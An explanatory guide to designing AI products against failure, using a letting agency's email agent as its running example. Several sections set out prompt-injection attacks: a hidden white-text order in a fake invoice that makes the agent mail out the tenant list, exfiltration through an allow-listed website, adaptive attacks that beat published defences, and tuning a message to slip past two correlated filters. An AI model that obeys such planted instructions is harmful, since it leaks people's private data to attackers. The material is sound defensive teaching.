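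A fire might leave five minutes or less, which was too little time for that. The team therefore changed file creation so that the system urgently made a minimum number of copies of each new file. The system could then handle sudden outages the same way as planned ones, without human action.

The team next considered the loss of a whole city. Several data centres can be in the same metropolitan area, so one tornado could destroy both disk copies of a file. The team called any such event a "meteor impact" and made the program that placed the copies take geography into account.

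Then the team considered disasters in two cities. The system would have replaced the missing copies before the second disaster if the two were far enough apart in time, but if they came close together, both disk copies might be gone. The team made "2+1" the default, so that at worst some files would be unavailable for about a day while the data survived. This let Google offer a yearly guarantee of 99.999999999% against losing data. At that rate, a customer with a billion files would expect to lose one about every hundred years.

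The team could decide not to keep both copies in the same city without estimating the probability of a meteor strike. The same few changes covered many causes of failure, and extra copies were cheap enough to make by default. Few AI failures have such a convenient remedy. For example, a backup can't make a tenant's leaked address secret again.

### When to stop

The storage team stopped listing failures before it got to natural disasters destroying three distant cities at once. Zunger reasoned that if that happened, the safety of their files would no longer be people's biggest problem. In general, a failure can be left off the list if nobody would still care about the product after it happened.

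When to stop listing failures depends on what the product does, and Zunger expects the stopping point to be different for a dating app and a pacemaker. The letting agency can leave out a war that empties the city, but it has to keep a flood on the list, because tenants would need the agency more than usual.

A team can also stop listing failures at the point where another team handles them. Google's older storage systems had a plan for restarting after a whole data centre lost power, but none for keeping files available during the outage. This was safe because the BS2 team planned for such outages. The letting agency can't rely on its language model supplier in the same way, because the supplier won't arrange a plumber for a tenant when the model is offline.

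A team should write down why it stopped where it did. Zunger calls legal risk the biggest obstacle to the method, because a company that has listed a danger can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Zunger advises listing the danger anyway and working with lawyers on a clear argument for doing no more, one the company could explain to a harmed customer.

#### Products that could cause the catastrophe

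The stopping rule works for storage because the disaster comes from outside the system. But if a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen that killed millions of people, most survivors wouldn't care whether the chatbot still worked. A literal reading of the rule would therefore remove the chatbot's worst possible failure from the list.

Zunger also gives a reason for stopping that avoids this absurd result, which is that there are always some risks a team can do nothing about. A storage team can't stop a meteor, but the chatbot's builders can stop it from giving dangerous help, or choose not to release it. For products like the chatbot, the rule needs another condition. A team should drop a failure only if nobody would need the product after the disaster and the product would neither cause the disaster nor make it worse.

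It is also a poor approach to assume that every failure will happen and plan the response when the failure is a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. The team has to decide beforehand what would make it stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that nine developers' policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. These promises can change. Anthropic, which METR counted in both groups, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

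These failures are all extremely severe, so a developer can't rank them by impact alone, and estimates of their likelihood are highly speculative. Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, mainly by asking which safeguards exist and how well they work. The developer would then start with the catastrophe that has the weakest safeguards against it.

Some failures will be missing from any list. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, describes how the petroleum industry separates known risks from unknown ones. A risk counts as known only when the company has documented it and either has a plan to reduce it or has management's explicit approval to accept it. After an accident or a near miss, investigators try to move the risks they discover into the known group. Nuclear plants go further, with so much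 redundancy that operators can often recover even from several failures nobody has seen before.

Zunger likewise wants a safety plan to cover failures nobody predicted. The letting agency could give its staff a way to switch off the agent and answer the mail themselves, which would help even if the problem was unexpected. Developers of more dangerous systems need safeguards that work before the harm occurs, because switching off a chatbot that has helped someone release a pathogen would not stop the pathogen from spreading.

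## Eliminating a failure or making it rarer and less severe

The letting agency put the leak of tenants' details at the top of its list. To decide what to change in the product, the team writes out each way the leak could happen, step by step, as a failure chain and looks at every step for an intervention point. In this chain, a document misleads the agent:

| Step | What happens | What the agency could change |
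|---|---|---|
| 1 | A swindler posing as a plumber emails an invoice. White text on the white page orders the reader to send a list of tenants to another address. | Accept invoices only from plumbers it already uses. |
| 2 | The mailbox passes all the text to the model, including the white text. | Remove text that a person couldn't see. |
| 3 | The model treats the hidden line as an instruction. | Mark the invoice as untrusted material. |
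| 4 | The agent looks up every tenant's name, email address and rent. | Let the agent open only the record of the tenancy it is dealing with. |
| 5 | The sending program mails the list to the swindler. | Let the program send only to addresses in the agency's records. |
| 6 | The swindler writes to the tenants in the agency's name, and some pay their rent into the wrong account. | Tell tenants that it never changes its bank details by email. |

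The steps have to be small, because a team that writes only "the agent leaks the tenant list" will probably think of one remedy, making the model better at spotting tricks.

Some of these changes block only the route the team wrote down. Removing invisible text wouldn't help if the swindler put the order in ordinary black text among the payment terms. The swindler could also break into the mailbox of a plumber the agency uses. That would defeat the changes at steps 1 and 5, because the plumber's address is in the agency's records. The change at step 4 works in both cases, since nobody can steal the full list through an agent that can't open it.

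A change can be useful even if it doesn't eliminate a failure. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, look for safeguards that prevent a dangerous state or make it less likely, and for ones that make a resulting loss less likely or less severe. They tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails and, with a language model's help, found 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard they worked on. When they examined the designs they had chosen, they found that nothing in their plan ensured anyone would look at the monitoring dashboard.

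### One change for several failures

After writing several chains, the team compares them to find changes that help with more than one. The agency might compare three changes across three scenarios:

| Change | An invoice contains a hidden order | A former partner asks where a tenant lives | A clerk enters two tenants under one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove invisible text | Helps if the order is invisible | No effect | No effect |
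| Open only the record that matches the sender | Protects the full list | Helps unless he writes from her account | No effect, because both tenants are in the same record |
| Keep contact details away from the agent | The swindler can't write to the tenants | The agent has no address to give | Neither tenant gets the other's address |

The third change helps in every column, although it wouldn't have been the obvious choice from looking at any of the chains. The agent doesn't need a tenant's email address to answer a message, because the sending program can fill it in. It doesn't need the flat's address to book a repair either, because the booking program can take that from the records and send it to a plumber on the agency's list without the model receiving it.

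The team should still check exactly what it has made impossible. The agent can no longer take an address from the tenancy records, but it reads email, and tenants often put their address at the bottom. The agency would also have to stop the agent from reading other tenants' correspondence and from saving addresses in its memory. Even then, a mix-up in the records could reveal one tenant's arrears to another.

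### Elimination and reduction

A team eliminates a failure when it changes the product so that the failure can't happen, often by dropping a feature or taking away a permission. If the failure can still happen, but less often or with less damage, the team has only reduced it. To tell the difference, the team can ask what would have to go wrong for the failure to happen anyway. If the answer is "the model makes a mistake" or "the employee doesn't notice", the change only reduces the failure.

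Engineers preferred elimination long before AI. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), puts the options in order:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design.
2. Reduce the risk by altering the design.
3. Add safety features or devices, such as the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked.
4. Add devices that warn people.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

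Under ISO 12100 (2010), the international standard for safe machinery, a manufacturer first makes the design itself safer, then adds guards and other protective measures, and finally gives users information about the remaining risks. The steps come in this order because a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas guards can fail, people remove them, and users don't always follow instructions.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. For risks they can't eliminate, they must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. They must also provide information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. But Article 9 puts elimination and reduction in the same step, while the military standard clearly ranks elimination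 above reduction. A provider could therefore keep a dangerous feature, make it somewhat safer and argue that it had followed Article 9. Zunger's method is stricter because it puts elimination first.

Providers don't have to comply with Article 9 yet. Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems in November 2025, and the EU adopted one in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

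The delay came partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes cosmetic and says that Brussels only bought time. A team designing a recruitment product now has little extra time, because the product will probably still be in use in December 2027 and its basic design will be hard to change by then.

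### Design measures for AI agents

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance lists the main design measures for AI systems. These measures are meant to limit the damage if the model misunderstands what people want, rather than make the model behave perfectly. Some can guarantee much more than others.

#### Separating instructions from untrusted content

Developers can make prompt injection less likely by labeling a document as untrusted or encoding it so that it looks different from the instructions, a technique Microsoft calls Spotlighting. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the model may still follow instructions in the document.

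*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system whose structure enforces a stricter separation. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any documents. A second model extracts facts from the documents but can't use tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a set of rules. In the letting agency, the plan might be "read the invoice, find the amount, enter it for approval", and nothing in the invoice could add a step that mails out the tenant list.

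CaMeL eliminates one kind of failure, in which a document changes what the agent sets out to do. A document could still contain false information, such as the wrong amount on an invoice. The defence also makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

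#### Least privilege and allow lists

Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Microsoft adds "least agency" for AI, which means withholding any tool or capability the system doesn't need. Giving the letting agency's AI agent no way to issue refunds eliminates the risk that a message tricks it into issuing one, whatever the model does.

The guarantee depends on what enforces the limit. Microsoft advises companies to have ordinary software that follows fixed rules, never AI, decide who may see what. An instruction to the model such as "don't open other tenants' records" isn't a permission limit, because a hidden instruction might override it.

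Permissions also tend to be wider than intended. Microsoft suggests a quick test, using an ordinary employee's account to ask the company's AI research assistant about a confidential project. If the assistant finds anything, the company has a leak to fix. The letting agency could run the same test by asking its own AI agent for a tenant's phone number.

An allow list limits an agent to named addresses, websites or tools. It eliminates contact with anything off the list, but an attacker may be able to exploit something on it. Suppose the list includes a website where anyone can create a page. An attacker could create a page there and use a hidden instruction to get the agent to request it with a tenant's name in the web address. The attacker would then receive the name without any email leaving the agency.

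#### Approval and output checks

Requiring a person's approval before an irreversible action makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because people approve things they shouldn't, as Microsoft's red team found. Approval works better when the agency asks for it rarely and shows the employee the facts they need. The agency can also make some actions reversible. If the sending program holds each message for an hour, an employee who notices a mistake at 10:20 can still cancel a message from 10:00.

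Output checks examine what the system is about to send. A fixed rule could block any message that contains a bank account number other than the agency's own, but an attacker might get past it by spelling out the digits. A model can also check the output. On The BlueHat Podcast, Zunger describes a customer service chatbot that edits its own draft, attaches a source to every statement and deletes any statement it can't support. He says this is how to "eliminate fabrications". In the sense used here, it only makes them rarer, because the editor is also a language model and may mistakenly keep a claim that its source doesn't support.

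If none of these measures is enough, the team may have to remove the feature. Microsoft says that when a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people affected, it should rethink the feature instead of accepting the risk by default.

### How well prompt injection defences work

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, which makes it look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including spotlighting, against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. For most of the twelve, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

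Anthropic's February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the success of injections depends on the setting and the number of attempts. In a coding test, none of the injections worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, at least one worked in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. These percentages are out of date because Anthropic has since released newer models. But a swindler can send many invoices, so a company choosing an agent should still ask how many attempts the supplier's figure allows.

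These results are a reason to focus on the later steps of the chain. A better model makes step 3 rarer, but the agency shouldn't rely on that alone. Limits on what the agent can open and where it can send things still apply after an injection succeeds.

### Two safeguards that fail together

Suppose the agency adds two safeguards against malicious messages, a filter on incoming mail and a check on outgoing replies, and each misses 1% of attacks. The share of attacks that get past both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, only if the two fail independently, meaning that an attack which gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the check.

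In general, the share of attacks that gets past both the filter and the check is the share the filter misses multiplied by the share *of those* that the check also misses. If the filter misses 1% of attacks and the check misses half of those, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% get past both, which is 50 times the first figure.

Shared causes can do this. Suppose that some attacks defeat both safeguards for the same reason, and that all other failures are independent. Each safeguard still misses 1% overall:

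| Share of each safeguard's misses due to the shared cause | Attacks that get past both, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | About 1,080 |
| 50% | About 5,030 |
| All | 10,000 |

When a tenth of the two safeguards' misses have a shared cause, about eleven times as many attacks get through as when none do. If all the misses do, the second safeguard stops no additional attacks.

Safeguards in an AI product can fail together for many reasons. The filter and the output check may use the same language model, or their developers may have trained them on the same examples of attacks. If the approving employee reads only the agent's summary of an invoice, a document that misleads the agent will probably mislead the employee too. Showing the employee the original invoice and the full reply makes the two safeguards more independent and takes almost no extra effort.

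*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to methods for keeping highly capable AI from causing catastrophes. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure the size of the overlap.

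They also argue that researchers should often choose a method that fails in different conditions from the existing ones, even if it fails more often. For the letting agency, if a second check misses 1% of attacks but shares half of its misses with the first, about 5,030 attacks per million get past both. If a cruder check misses 5%, independently of the first, only 500 do. A fixed limit on who can receive mail may work better alongside an AI filter than a second AI filter would.

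An attacker can also create the overlap on purpose by finding a message that gets past the filter, then keeping it and varying the rest of the attack until the reply gets past the output check. A miss rate measured on a random collection of attacks is of little use for predicting how often this will succeed.

### Microsoft's Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and lets the user search them. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release a preview on 18 June with a new line of computers. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah then released a tool that could extract the contents of Recall's unencrypted database.

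Microsoft first tried to keep the release date. It announced that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove they were present before searching, and that it had encrypted the search index. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, it decided to give the preview only to volunteer testers at first, according to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024).

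The redesign went much further. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes a design in which screenshots stay encrypted and Windows processes them in a protected area of memory called an enclave. Users can remove Recall altogether. Microsoft's security staff spent months attacking the new design, and an outside company also tested it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash* reports that Microsoft offered the preview in April 2025, about ten months late, to everyone outside the European Economic Area with a compatible computer.

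Most of these changes reduce the failure without eliminating it. The change to the default setting eliminates it for people who never turn Recall on, because they have no screenshots to steal. It does less for anyone who sends a private message to a Recall user, since the message may end up in a screenshot. A filter is meant to keep out passwords and card numbers, but Microsoft says only that it "helps reduce" their storage. After setup, users can unlock Recall with a PIN if the face or fingerprint reader doesn't work, so a violent husband who knows his wife's PIN might be able to look through what she has been reading.

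In March 2026 Hagenah reported another way to get the screenshots. He considers the enclave sound, but the program that displays the screenshots runs outside it. Malicious software running under the user's account can wait until the user unlocks Recall, insert its own code into the display program and copy what the enclave has decrypted. Microsoft closed the case in April, saying that this was within Recall's documented design. Such software could already do a lot of damage on most computers, but with Recall it can also copy screenshots that were already saved, instead of only recording the screen from then on.

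Recall is still available, although Windows removes it by default from computers that businesses manage, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*. In early 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said that Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to rework the idea.

Anyone who diagrammed the system and asked who could read the database would have found the original problem, which was that a malicious program running under the user's account could read it. During design, the team could have changed the default setting and planned the enclave before building everything around an open database. Instead, Microsoft had to do this work in public view after announcing the product, with the launch date days away. It has published no figures on what the delay cost, and building the enclave would have taken time in any case. It is also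 not publicly known whether the team missed the problem or knew about it and accepted it.

An early analysis might also have led to a different product. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, October 2026) describes an experimental Microsoft app that stores only what the user chooses to save. It takes no automatic screenshots, so it can't record a password just because one was on the screen. Users have to install it themselves, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. Microsoft hasn't announced the app or confirmed any connection with Recall.

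This design eliminates a whole group of failures by giving up the ability to find things users forgot to save. It also introduces new failures. The version under test can use cloud AI models and may let other companies' AI tools read what the user has saved, so a hidden instruction in a saved web page could reach those tools too.

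## Leaving users to protect themselves

Some failures are easier for the user to fix than for the company. A tenant can see at once that the letting agency's AI agent has booked a repair for a day when they'll be away. Zunger's method therefore lets a team respond to a failure by giving users a way to solve it themselves. The agency could offer several controls of this kind:

| Control | How someone could use it | When it wouldn't help |
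|---|---|---|
| Block | A tenant tells the agent not to answer anyone who claims to write for them. | A former partner writes from the tenant's own account. |
| Undo | A tenant cancels a repair that the agent booked by mistake. | The tenant reads the email after the plumber has come. |
| Delete | A tenant removes a false note from the agent's memory. | The tenant doesn't know that the note exists. |
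| Report | A tenant flags a reply that gives dangerous advice. | Nobody reads the reports until Monday. |
| Check a source | A tenant opens the clause of the lease that a reply cites. | Another clause changes the answer, and the reply omits it. |
| Override | An employee moves a repair up the agent's list. | The agent's summary leaves out the smell of gas. |

### Abusive comments

On The BlueHat Podcast, Zunger discusses harassment on a social network. Some cruel comments will get past any filter, so the team has to plan for what happens when a woman finds one under her post. She wants the comment removed and its writer kept away from her, while the company wants to know which rule the comment broke, whether the writer is a danger to others, and whether this is a private quarrel. If the "report abuse" button opens a long form, the company gets its information, but she has to deal with the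 comment for longer.

Zunger says that distress rises within half a second to two seconds but takes minutes to subside. If the comment stays on the screen, each further look raises the user's distress again before it has faded. Zunger therefore wants users to be done with the problem within five seconds of seeing the comment. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and Zunger cites no experiment for any of the timings. But the design doesn't depend on the exact figure, since a long form would take too long even if the limit were fifteen seconds.

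The solution is to separate the two steps. One button hides the comment immediately, without any questions. The company can ask for details afterwards, or look for patterns in its own data. For example, if strangers report one person's comments unusually often, that person is probably harassing people. Zunger also advises moderators to log comments that almost broke a rule, because experienced harassers learn exactly how far they can go. An account with many such comments may deserve removal even if no single comment does.

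People also abuse reporting tools by joining together to report someone they dislike, hoping the company will close the account. Separating the steps limits the damage, because a button that hides a comment only from the person who pressed it can't be used to silence anyone else. Someone should read the actual comments before the company closes an account, since a hundred people acting together can make an innocent user look like a harasser. Zunger makes an exception for comments under a user's own post, which the user should be free to remove for any reason.

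Blocking can be dangerous when the harasser knows the victim. Alex Chan, in a talk summarised in the University of Bristol's *Assume the worst*, warns that blocking can provoke retaliation, and suggests letting users mute people or block them secretly. A muted harasser may still send threats that the victim needs to know about, so the product should keep the messages where the victim can find them.

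### Warnings, confidence and sources

Users will notice when an AI system insults them, but they may miss a wrong answer because it can look exactly like a right one. Companies try to keep users from relying too much on AI systems by adding warnings, showing how confident the system is, or giving explanations and sources.

General warnings have mixed results. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, and the others changed 15.3%. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Because either diagnosis was defensible, it also measured how often students took advice, not how often they accepted errors.

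A reminder did better in an experiment with 400 people, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Participants answered hard logic questions, saw advice from a language model, and could then change their answers. When bad advice contradicted their first answer, people resisted it 44% of the time without a reminder and 56% of the time with a line telling them to verify the information. Those who saw the reminder were no less willing to take good advice. But the reminder didn't clearly improve people's judgement when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Highlighting words with high model uncertainty also helped people resist bad advice on the logic questions, but they seemed to take good advice less often too, although that drop could be due to chance.

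The medical students rarely took the AI's advice even without a warning, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. Bo and colleagues' participants relied on AI advice much more. They also saw the reminder only a few times, and the researchers caution that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

Explanations can make overreliance worse. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults factual questions that most people get wrong. Each participant saw replies from an AI system, half of them incorrect, with or without an explanation and links to sources. They agreed with the AI's answer this often:

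| Reply | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources, and even then they accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. One self-contradicting answer said that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Longer explanations don't seem to help either. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which the extra length made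 301 participants more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right from wrong.

Sources help less than they could because people often don't open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked on only about 12% of them. The sample is tiny, but these students had been told to evaluate the answers, so ordinary users may click even less.

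Chatbot answers often include no link for users to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied real conversations with chatbots. In 368,644 exchanges where the chatbot had said something checkable, 31.9% of its replies appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. Some links may be missing from the records, which also don't show whether users checked an answer elsewhere.

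Confidence labels have a different problem because people disagree about what they mean. Some of the eight users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the same paper's experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources slightly changed how people rated a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether its answer was correct. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the labels would change what people do.

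Users can reasonably choose not to check an AI's replies. Suppose the letting agency's AI agent gets one reply in 200 wrong, and a tenant needs two minutes to check a reply against the lease. Checking every reply would take tenants 400 minutes, almost seven hours, for each mistake they found. If the agent could mark the ten riskiest replies in every 200, and the mistake was among them, checking those ten would take only 20 minutes.

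Research gives some support for these more specific warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies, found the weakest evidence for general warnings and better results for measures that make checking easier. In one of the studies, people who were told where an AI system tended to fail became better at finding its errors in three kinds of task. The agency could similarly mark replies about eviction or legal deadlines and show the relevant clause beside them.

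### Human review of automated decisions

An employee or official who reviews an AI system's output needs to notice errors too, and training doesn't guarantee that they will. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted, and it scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free suggestions.

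AI assistance can make a reviewer more accurate overall but less likely to catch the AI's errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied debt cases that a creditor can win because the debtor hasn't responded. Assisted reviewers did at least as well as unassisted reviewers on each of seven legal requirements, and about ten percentage points better on whether the debt was too old to enforce. But when the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to reach the right answer slightly less often than unassisted ones. If a company added the reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes, the better average could hide that the safeguard isn't working.

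The share of recommendations that reviewers accept doesn't show whether review works. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that Spanish police accepted about 95% of VioGén's scores, while judges in one trial followed an American pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, so overriding it can help, but it also reports evidence that racial bias may explain some overrides. A company therefore has to count the overrides and check whether they were right.

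Reviewers are also less likely to correct an AI's suggestions when this takes extra work, as an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found. Zunger sees this problem in VioGén, which was supposed to save the police time but required them to write a justification when they overruled it. The letting agency could make the same mistake. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing a new reply, an employee with 200 drafts to read will approve too many.

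*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several things reviewers need. They must know that they may overrule the system, and their training should include cases where it is wrong. They need to see its confidence, reasons and limits when they make the decision. Overruling it also mustn't hurt their careers, as it may if managers judge staff by how many cases they finish. The letting agency therefore shouldn't rank employees by the number of drafts they approve.

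### When it is fair to leave a failure to users

Relying on users to prevent harm is compatible with Zunger's view that "operator error" is really bad design if the company remains responsible for what happens when a user doesn't act. A button for hiding comments gives the user a choice, but a notice that says "check important information" may do little more than give the company an excuse when something goes wrong.

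The excuse may not work in court. Blanchard and colleagues recount that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

A company also can't fairly expect users to be suspicious of a product while encouraging them to trust it. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks dropping medical disclaimers may be a way to win trust and increase use. The experiments suggest that restoring a general disclaimer wouldn't protect patients much, so the companies would still need better safeguards.

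It is fair to leave a failure to users only if three conditions hold:

1. The user can notice the failure before it does serious harm. Otherwise they have no reason to use the control.
2. The user has the time and means to act, and can do so safely. A block button fails this condition if using it could lead a violent man to retaliate.
3. The user is the person at risk. They then have a reason to act, and can decide for themselves how much risk to accept. An employee shouldn't accept a risk on a tenant's behalf just to save time.

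The button for hiding a comment meets all three conditions when the comment is an insult. The woman sees it, can hide it in a second, and is the person it was meant to hurt. It fails the second condition if the comment contains her home address, because strangers can still read the comment after she hides it from herself. The company has to remove it for everyone.

The officer's power to override VioGén fails all three. An officer often couldn't tell that a score was too low, especially if the woman had been too frightened to answer fully. Correcting it took the officer extra work, while the woman bore the risk. The override was still worth having, since an officer might know something the software didn't, but it couldn't be the only safeguard against scores that were too low.

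A team should test these conditions with real users, because a system that works well alone may work badly when people use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public tried to identify the illness in medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than people who didn't use the models.

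Before launch, the letting agency could ask ten volunteers to book a repair, send each a confirmation with the wrong date, and see how many correct it. If three miss the mistake, the agency needs another safeguard for people like them, such as a call from the plumber the day before.

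## Response plans for failures that still happen

The letting agency has kept contact details away from its AI agent, but the agent can still find a tenant's address in an email and pass it on. The team's last step is to decide what to do when a failure like this happens.

Even a failure that the team thinks it has eliminated needs a few lines in the response plan, because the team could be wrong, as the makers of the Therac-25 were.

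### What a plan contains

The agency might write this plan for the day its agent tells an outsider where a tenant lives. The first table tells staff what to do, and the second lists the decisions that will come up:

| Step | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Signal | A tenant or employee reports the leak by phone, or a nightly search of sent mail finds a tenant's street name in a reply to an outsider. |
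| First action | Whoever learns of it presses the button that stops all the agent's outgoing mail. They don't look for the cause yet. |
| Call | They phone the duty manager, or the director if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes. |
| Next | The manager phones the tenant on the number the tenant has marked as safe, and never emails. |

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know |
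|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to stay at home tonight? | The tenant, with help from the police or a shelter | Who has the address, and since when |
| Will the agency pay for a hotel or new locks? | The duty manager, up to £1,000 | What the tenant wants to do |
| Who else needs a call? | The duty manager | Which other replies contained an address |
| When can the agent send mail again? | The director | What caused the leak, and how the repair did in tests |

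Writing the plan also shows the agency what it still has to build, such as the button, the search of sent mail and a place in the records for a safe phone number. Zunger treats these gaps as one of the main sources of product requirements.

In a 2026 post on incident response, Microsoft recommends putting one person in command, who doesn't have to be the best technical expert. Staff should stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. They should also be able to raise a false alarm without being punished for it. If an employee stops the agent's mail by mistake, some tenants wait an hour for a reply, but if the employee hesitates over a real leak, someone could die.

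An untested plan may fail because of a detail, such as a manager who switches off their phone at night. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes hour-long role-playing exercises in which people make decisions about an invented AI failure. The letting agency could run one on a Saturday evening.

### From manual to automatic

The plan for a leaked address is almost entirely manual, which is reasonable for something that may happen once in ten years. Zunger describes a range of responses. At one end, people get an alert and work out what to do. As a failure becomes more frequent, it makes sense to build software that handles the common cases and passes the odd ones to people. At the other end, people hardly ever get involved. Beyond that, the team redesigns the product so that the failure can't occur. Each step along the range costs more to build and less to run:

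| Failure | Frequency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals an address. | Perhaps once in ten years | Staff follow the written plan. |
| The agent books two plumbers for one repair. | Three times a month | A program spots the double booking and drafts a cancellation, and an employee sends it. |
| The tenancy database doesn't answer. | Several times a day | The agent waits and tries again. A program alerts an employee after ten minutes. |
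| The agent attaches the wrong lease. | 20 times a day | An engineer changes the product so that a program picks the lease. |

A failure can become more frequent and need a different response even if the product gets no worse. If the agency sold its agent to 99 other agencies of the same size, there would be 300 double bookings a month, or ten a day, and the person sending the cancellations would need a better tool.

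An automatic response also needs a reliable signal. Microsoft's 2026 playbook for investigating AI incidents treats a jailbreak flag from its software as a possible attack, not a confirmed one, according to TechInformed. If one person uses its Copilot assistant more than 50 times in an hour, the activity is worth checking, but it could be a keen user or a test.

This problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of innocent messages. Out of 100,000 messages, the detector will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so only 9% of the flagged messages are attacks. An automatic response to a flag should therefore be easy to reverse, such as holding the message until someone reads it rather than closing the sender's account.

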